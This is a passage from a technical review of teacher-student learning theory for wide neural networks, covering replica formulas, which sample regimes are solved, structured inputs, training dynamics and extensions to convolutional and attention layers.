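With a second hidden layer, the strengths of the features matter much less. Nguyen and Barbier adapted the formula of Barbier and colleagues for deep networks to a teacher with $k_1$ and $k_2$ hidden units and unequal readouts. They assumed that the activation has neither a linear nor a quadratic part and rescaled it so that $g(1)=1$. If $q_0$ is the overlap of the first layer and $q_i$ that of the weights into second-layer unit $i$, the error is

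$$\varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{k_2}v_i^2\left[1-g\big(g(q_0)\,q_i\big)\right].$$

As before with such activations, the student has to learn both layers at once.

When the teacher has one hidden layer and $\beta>1/2$, the student learns the strongest feature after order $d$ samples, because that feature has only $d$ weights. With two hidden layers, even the strongest second-layer feature depends on all the first-layer units, so the student has to learn all $k_1d$ first-layer weights. It learns nothing until $n$ is of order $k_1d$, whatever the readouts are, and then it learns the first layer and the strongest second-layer features together in one jump. For the modified tanh with $\Delta=0.1$, the formula predicts this jump at about 2.5 samples per first-layer weight in a very large network with power-law readouts, compared with the 5.0 above for equal readouts and all widths equal to $d$.

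After the jump, the error is of order $k_1d/n$ for every distribution of strengths. The student learns the remaining second-layer features one by one, and about $(n/k_1)^{1/(2\beta)}$ of them are learnable. This is the one-layer formula with $k_1$ in place of $d$, because each feature now has $k_1$ weights. But each newly learned feature lowers the error by only a fraction of order $1/d$, so the error curve shows no visible steps.

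Nguyen and Barbier checked the error curve with HMC for $d=k_1=k_2=100$, again starting from the teacher's first layer and its learnable second-layer features. Because of this starting point, the check does not test the position of the jump or the effective width. Removing the linear part of the activation is also a real restriction here, unlike in a network with one hidden layer. With a linear part, the first layer can begin to align before the second, as in the rescaled tanh network. The first layer would probably still need order $k_1d$ samples, because its units have effective readouts of similar size even when the readouts themselves follow a power law.

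## Which regimes are solved and which are not

The table covers fully connected networks with about as many samples as parameters, and a few neighbouring cases that need fewer or more samples.

| Width | Samples | Activation | Hidden layers | Learning rule | What the student learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed $k$ | order $d$ | sign and others | 1 | Bayes-optimal | individual units, above a threshold | Theorem by Aubin and colleagues, given one technical condition |
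| $\gamma d$ | order $d$ | odd and smooth | any fixed number | Bayes-optimal | the linear part | Theorem by Camilli and colleagues |
| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | quadratic | 1 | Bayes-optimal | the quadratic matrix | Theorem by Xu and colleagues, for noisy labels and $\gamma\neq1$ |
| $d$ or more | order $d^2$ | quadratic | 1 | loss minimisation | the quadratic matrix, with shrunken eigenvalues | Theorem by Erba and colleagues |
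| below $d$ | order $d^2$ | quadratic | 1 | loss minimisation | the strongest directions of the matrix | Replica formula; an analysis of training agrees, and so do simulations |
| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | $\mu_2=0$ | 1 | Bayes-optimal | the linear part, then individual units | Replica formula with a partial proof; simulations agree |
| $\gamma d$ | far more than $d$ | $\mu_2=0$, units of unequal strength | 1 | Bayes-optimal | units in order of strength | Cavity argument; simulations agree |
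| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | $\mu_2\neq0$ | 1 | Bayes-optimal | the quadratic matrix, then individual units | Replica formula with an approximate step; simulations mostly agree |
| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | $\mu_2=0$ | 2 | Bayes-optimal | the first layer, then the second | Replica formula with an approximate step; simulations agree |
| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | $\mu_1=\mu_2=0$ | 3 or more | Bayes-optimal | all layers at once | Replica formula; small simulations agree |
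| $\gamma d$ | more than order $d^2$, each used once | any | 1 | stochastic gradient descent | the linear part, the quadratic part, then individual units | Equations up to the start of alignment, then only a time estimate |
| $\gamma d$ | order $d^2$ | any except quadratic | 1 or more | loss minimisation | unknown | Open |

The last column is based on the latest papers on each case. Girardin and colleagues wrote about loss minimisation in June 2026 and Zhou and colleagues about training in October 2026, but the formulas for deep networks date from 2025, so a newer proof may have made an entry out of date.

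Every row assumes labels from a random teacher, and nearly every row assumes inputs with independent Gaussian entries. In the Bayes-optimal rows, the student is also given everything about the teacher except its weights. The solved loss-minimising rows don't need this information, but only because the activation is quadratic. The formulas of Barbier and colleagues also allow labels that are not real-valued, such as the sign of the teacher's output, but all their simulations use real-valued labels with Gaussian noise.

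### Inputs with structure

Real inputs are correlated. Neighbouring pixels of an image, for example, tend to have similar brightness. The simplest model of this is a Gaussian input $x$ with a covariance matrix $C$, scaled so that its eigenvalues average one. We can write $x=C^{1/2}\tilde x$, where $\tilde x$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. The network is then equivalent to one that receives $\tilde x$ and has weight vectors $C^{1/2}w_i$. The weights within each unit now depend on each other, but different units remain independent.

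If the activation has no quadratic part, the replica calculation needs only the independence between units. The free entropy formula therefore keeps its form, except that the function $\psi$ now describes the estimation of all the weights of one unit together, instead of a single weight. For Gaussian weights, Barbier and colleagues find

$$\psi_C(x)=\frac12\int\left[xs-\ln(1+xs)\right]\rho_C(s)\,ds,$$

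where $\rho_C$ is the eigenvalue density of $C$. Setting the derivative of the free entropy to zero then gives, for equal readouts,

$$Q=\int s\;\frac{\hat Qs}{1+\hat Qs}\;\rho_C(s)\,ds.$$

The fraction is the overlap that the student reaches along input directions of variance $s$. Each direction also contributes in proportion to $s$, because directions with higher variance have more influence on the output. The student therefore learns the most influential weights most accurately. The integrand is convex in $s$, so for a given signal strength $\hat Q$, any spread in the eigenvalues makes the overlap larger than it would be for unstructured inputs.

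For example, suppose half of the input directions have variance 1.8 and the other half 0.2. For tanh(2x) with $\gamma=0.5$, $\Delta=0.1$ and equal readouts, the formula predicts that alignment starts at $\alpha\approx1.2$, compared with 1.76 for unstructured inputs. With $d=200$, that is about 48,000 samples instead of 70,000.

Barbier and colleagues tested the effect with covariance matrices $C = AA^\top/d_0$, where $A$ is a $d\times d_0$ Gaussian matrix. The inputs vary in few directions when $d_0$ is small, and $C$ approaches the identity as $d_0$ grows. The experiments used $d=150$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\tanh(2x)$ activations and Gaussian readouts. The optimal error was lower for structured inputs, and the error curves quickly approached the one for unstructured inputs as $d_0/d$ grew.

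Non-Gaussian inputs are a harder test. The theory assumes only that the network's outputs are Gaussian, so it predicts that replacing the inputs with Gaussian vectors of the same covariance doesn't change the optimal error. Barbier and colleagues checked this first on artificial inputs, made by passing Gaussian vectors with half as many entries as the final input through a random ReLU layer, and then on MNIST images of handwritten digits.

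To reduce the computation needed for sampling, they averaged blocks of pixels to shrink each $28\times28$ image to $12\times12$, which gives $d=144$ inputs. They labelled the images with a random teacher network that had 72 hidden units, tanh(2x) activation, Gaussian readouts and $\Delta=0.1$. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so $\alpha$ could go up to $60{,}000/144^2\approx2.9$, or almost six images per inner weight.

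The errors of the sampled students agreed with the theory except at low $\alpha$, probably because a few eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix are much larger than the rest. The formula depends only on the density of the eigenvalues, which a few among 144 hardly change, even though their directions contain a lot of the images' variation. One could test this explanation by removing those directions from the images and repeating the comparison.

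The labels in the experiment were unrelated to which digit an image shows, and the student received the teacher's readouts. Agreement therefore means only that the theory still holds when pixels have realistic correlations, not that it predicts how well a network recognises digits.

With a quadratic part, the problem is open even for Gaussian inputs. The student would have to recover

$$C^{1/2}\,W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,W\,C^{1/2}$$

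from a noisy copy, where the rows of $W$ are the weight vectors. The eigenvectors of this matrix tend to line up with those of $C$, so they are no longer equally likely to point in any direction, and the HCIZ integral does not apply in the form that solved the quadratic network. A ReLU network trained on the same images is therefore outside the theory. The missing piece is a formula for the error of denoising such a matrix, and two groups of directions with different variances would be a natural first case. Barbier and colleagues also list richer models of data that nobody has combined with this regime, such as mixtures of clusters and inputs with a hierarchical structure.

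### Activations with a quadratic part

For unstructured Gaussian inputs, the formula for ReLU is probably not exact, because Barbier and colleagues replace the true distribution of the students' quadratic matrices with a simpler one.

Without this replacement, the same steps lead to a well-defined estimation problem. An observer sees every entry of a Gaussian weight matrix $W$ through independent noise, with signal strength $\hat Q$, and also sees its quadratic matrix $M$ through noise, with signal strength $\hat R_2$. The task is to calculate how much the two observations together reveal about $W$. Each observation alone is easy to handle, because a noisy view of $W$ separates into independent problems for single weights and a noisy view of $M$ is ordinary matrix denoising. The combination is hard because the noisy view of $W$ already reveals the approximate directions of $M$'s eigenvectors,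 so the usual average over all rotations no longer describes what the observer knows.

Solving this problem would remove the approximation and leave only the assumptions that the theory for $\mu_2=0$ also makes. A candidate formula would have to agree with three known results. For a purely quadratic activation, it must give no alignment at any width, as the theorem of Xu and colleagues implies. It must reproduce the narrow-network error as $\gamma$ goes to zero, and the error of the noisy linear model as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The present formula disagrees with the first result when the network is narrower than its input.

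Simulations can best tell candidates apart by locating the transition, where competing formulas for ReLU can differ noticeably.

### Deep networks with ordinary activations

If the activation has a linear part, a student with $L$ hidden layers may or may not separate each weight matrix from the next, so there are $2^{L-1}$ ways to divide the layers into groups, each learned as a whole. A complete theory has to compare them all, which means 512 for ten layers. Within each group, some units may also align before others. If the activation also has a quadratic part, as ReLU does, the theory has to include quadratic matrices of the weights and of their products.

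Barbier and colleagues regard this as a purely practical difficulty, which may be too optimistic. Their two-layer formula uses an approximate step for a product of two matrices. A three-layer tanh network would need a similar step for a product of three, given partial knowledge of any of the factors. Errors from such steps could add up with depth.

Comparison with experiments is also difficult, because samplers have worked only on three-layer networks so small that the corrections to the large-$d$ formulas matter. Settling which strategy the optimal student uses would require either much faster samplers or a proof for a simple case. A two-layer network whose first activation is linear might be simple enough, because the first layer then matters only through its product with the second.

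### Students that differ from their teachers

In practice, nobody knows the rule behind the labels, and the student's architecture is at best a guess. In the theory, a mismatch of this kind breaks the symmetry between teacher and student. Let $K_{00}$ be the variance of the teacher's output, $K_{01}$ the covariance between the teacher's output and that of a student drawn from the posterior, and $K_{12}$ the covariance between two such students. Averaging over many students gives the error

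$$K_{00}-2K_{01}+K_{12}.$$

The covariances $K_{12}$ and $K_{01}$ are equal for a matched student but differ for a mismatched one, so the mismatched calculation needs separate overlaps between students and between student and teacher. Replica symmetry is also no longer guaranteed in the mismatched case.

Barbier and colleagues expect their theory to extend without major changes to a teacher with a different architecture from the student's, provided it is still fully connected. The quadratic case supports this, since the theory there already handles a student wider or narrower than its teacher. Barbier and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the teacher's inner weights were $+1$ or $-1$ but the student assumed Gaussian weights. The sampler still stalled at the same error as with a matched student, as one would expect in the universal phase. After alignment, the distribution of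 the weights matters, and no formula covers a student with the wrong prior.

A target that is not a network is harder to analyse, because there are no teacher units whose overlaps with the trained units could summarise the problem. Kernel theories apply to a fixed dataset with arbitrary labels, but they assume few samples relative to parameters. A theory that handled arbitrary labels with as many samples as parameters would come closest to describing practice.

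### Minimising a loss with a general activation

To find the weights that minimise a loss, physicists give each set of weights a probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{loss}/T)$ and then let the temperature $T$ go to zero. The replica method can handle this in principle, but replica symmetry fails if the good weights form separate clusters, because two students from the same cluster then resemble each other more than two from different clusters. This cannot happen in the Bayes-optimal setting or with a convex loss, which covers the quadratic student with $k\ge d$. Neither exception applies to a ReLU or tanh student trained by minimising a loss.

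Replica symmetry is already in doubt for quadratic students narrower than $d$, which should be easier to analyse. Zhou and colleagues found another kind of obstacle in ReLU networks. If all readouts equal one, a student unit can align with a teacher unit or point in exactly the opposite direction. Both signs fit the even parts of the activation equally well, but only the correct one gives a perfect copy of the teacher. The signs don't change once they are set during training, so the student stays in a suboptimal state, with a fraction of wrong signs that depends on the starting weights.

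Two results are missing. One is a formula for the lowest training loss and the corresponding test error of a network such as a ReLU student with a given width and weight penalty, including a check that replica symmetry is stable. The other is an account of which minimum training actually reaches. The formula alone could be misleading, because the ReLU example shows that the end state depends on more than the loss. Extra width and trainable readouts may make this less of a problem in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which slightly wider ReLU students escaped the wrong signs.

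### Following training from a random start

For general activations, the most complete account of training at extensive width covers the early stage. Zhou and colleagues consider a student with as many units as its teacher, noiseless labels and readouts fixed at one. The student trains by stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, using each sample once. They track averages of powers of the $k^2$ overlaps between student and teacher units, rather than each overlap separately.

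At first the overlaps look like Gaussian numbers of size $1/\sqrt d$, and the averages of their first and second powers determine those of all higher powers, so the equations form a closed system. The student learns the linear part after about $d/\eta$ samples and the quadratic part after about $d^2/\eta$. In simulations with $d=100$ and 400 hidden units, the predicted test error closely matched the measured error until the error levelled off. For a quadratic activation, the equations described all of training.

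The plateau ends when some overlaps grow large. The linear and quadratic parts can't cause this, because the student has already matched them. The pull towards a particular teacher unit comes from the next part of the activation, of degree $r$, where $r=3$ for tanh and $r=4$ for ReLU. An overlap $\omega$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\eta\,\omega^{r-1}}{kd}.$$

The growth is slowest at the beginning. Each unit starts with $k$ small random overlaps, and the largest is about $\sqrt{\ln k/k}$. Integrating from there gives a time of order

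$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{(\ln k)^{(r-2)/2}},$$

which is $k^{2.5}/\sqrt{\ln k}$ for tanh and $k^3/\ln k$ for ReLU if the learning rate stays fixed. In larger networks, however, the noise of single-sample gradients should eventually force the learning rate down, and the estimate then rises to $k^r/(\ln k)^{r-2}$.

In simulations with $\eta=0.1$ and $k=d$ up to 560, the measured times followed the shorter estimate. Zhou and colleagues explain this by an effect they call quadratic shielding. The student quickly corrects errors in its linear and quadratic parts, which keeps pulling the weights back towards those that match the teacher's quadratic matrix, and much of the gradient noise averages out. For ReLU this allows a learning rate about 75 times as large but does not change the power of $k$. The argument assumes that the weights stay exactly matched, but in real training they match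 only on average.

No closed description exists for the dynamics after the plateau. About $k$ of the $k^2$ overlaps leave the Gaussian bulk, at different times. Five numbers are enough to track a student whose units each start slightly aligned with a particular teacher unit, but they cannot describe the transition from a random start.

We can infer little from these results about training on a fixed dataset of order $d^2$ samples, which a student reuses many times. Order $k^{2.5}$ fresh samples is more data than the interpolation regime provides. In that regime, Barbier and colleagues measured escape times that seem to grow exponentially with $d$ when the readouts are equal. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how many new samples a student needs, and the second how many passes it needs over a dataset smaller than that. Zhou and colleagues point out that in narrower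 networks, reusing samples lets a student learn some directions from far fewer samples, so their estimate may not hold for repeated passes. Settling this would require equations that describe a student from its random start, through alignment, to its final error while it reuses the same samples. Martin and colleagues give such equations for quadratic networks, where alignment does not occur.

### Proving that alignment is hard

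The evidence that alignment is computationally hard comes from simulations of a few algorithms, but a proof would have to cover every algorithm with a reasonable running time. An unconditional proof would also imply that P is different from NP, because if P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could find weights that fit the data. Researchers therefore usually prove weaker results for problems like this. They show either that a broad family of methods fails, such as all predictions that are low-degree polynomials of the data, or that solving the problem would also solve another one that is widely believed to be hard.

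If one-pass gradient descent aligns a tanh network with equal readouts from about $k^3/\ln k$ samples, then a hardness result can hold only for datasets between the optimal threshold, which is of order $d^2$, and order $d^3$ at most. For ReLU the upper limit is of order $d^4$, apart from logarithms. Neither upper limit has been proved, because Zhou and colleagues derived the training times heuristically.

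A proof should also explain why the readouts matter. The measured escape times do not rule out that the problem is hard with equal readouts and easy with Gaussian ones. In that case, a general claim that networks of extensive width are hard to learn would be false.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of an image, so it has fewer weights than a fully connected network, which changes the regime. For a $28\times28$ image, a fully connected layer with 100 units has 78,400 weights, whereas 100 filters of size $5\times5$ have only 2,500. If the filters keep a fixed size while the image grows, the number of weights is no longer of order $d^2$, and $n/d^2$ is the wrong ratio to hold fixed. Each label also depends on the same filter's responses to many patches. If neighbouring patches overlap, these responses are dependent even when the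 pixels are independent, so one would have to check the Gaussian assumption again.

The kernel theories of convolutional networks assume scarce data. Barbier and colleagues name convolutional networks as a next step for their method but do not say which scaling they would choose. Calculating the exact error for even one convolutional layer with about as many samples as weights would be new, provided that the filter size and the number of filters both grow with the image size.

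### Attention and transformers

Language models combine fully connected layers with attention, which lets each token use information from the others. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each a $d$-dimensional vector, an attention head gives every pair a score proportional to $x_a^\top Sx_b$, where the $d\times d$ matrix $S$ is the product of the trainable query and key matrices. For each token $a$, a softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much token $a$ takes from each token $b$.

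Much of the exact theory simplifies the attention head until only one unknown vector is left. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows that if the query does not depend on the text, the scores become $u\cdot x_b$, where $u$ is a fixed combination of the columns of the key matrix. The head then has $d$ unknowns no matter how wide its matrices are, and a few order parameters can describe its training by stochastic gradient descent.

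With one vector per head, the natural amount of data is $n$ proportional to $d$, and the problem resembles a committee machine with few units. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) considers a task in which a single token, whose position varies from text to text, determines the answer. It compares softmax with other ways of turning scores into weights and finds that only softmax can reach the lowest possible error with unlimited data. For $n$ proportional to $d$, it uses the replica method, assuming replica symmetry, to predict the test error of the loss minimiser. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves an exact formula for the test error under a particular training procedure on a different task, classifying texts in which only a few tokens matter.

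*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) derives equations for the loss minimiser of a multi-head attention layer and studies how much data the heads need before they specialise. The number of heads and the length of the text stay fixed while $d$ and $n$ grow together, so this setting is also closer to the narrow networks of the 1990s than to extensive width.

A full matrix $S$ has order $d^2$ unknowns, which brings attention into the interpolation regime. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) treats this case. Its teacher maps $T$ Gaussian tokens to a $T\times T$ table of outputs through one or more hidden symmetric matrices $S$ whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. The same condition made the quadratic network solvable. With a single token, the score is $x^\top Sx$, which is what a quadratic network computes. A longer text adds scores between different tokens,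 so each sample provides several measurements of the same matrix.

The similarity extends to loss minimisation. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) studies the learning curves and weight spectra of a single head. According to Girardin and colleagues, the head's error follows the same scaling laws as that of a quadratic network if the key and query matrices are at least as wide as $d$. They expect their own results for narrower quadratic networks to carry over to narrower heads, which matters because the heads of a real transformer are usually much narrower than $d$.

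Much of the difficulty comes from having to learn from random samples. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies a learner that chooses its inputs and receives exact answers from a single attention head whose matrix and output vector are unknown. The learner recovers the output vector with $d$ single-token queries, then recovers the matrix one column at a time with $d$ two-token queries per column. For $d=200$ that is 40,200 queries, one per parameter, and the computation takes polynomial time. Random, noisy samples do not isolate a column in this way, so the learner has to separate all the unknowns statistically.

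None of these models is a transformer. A transformer block passes the output of its attention heads through a fully connected layer with a general activation and adds the result to its input. The hidden units therefore receive tokens that the heads have already mixed, and the tokens of a real text already depend on each other before that mixing. A solution for even one block would have to treat the matrix problem of attention together with the alignment of individual hidden units, with as many predicted tokens as parameters.
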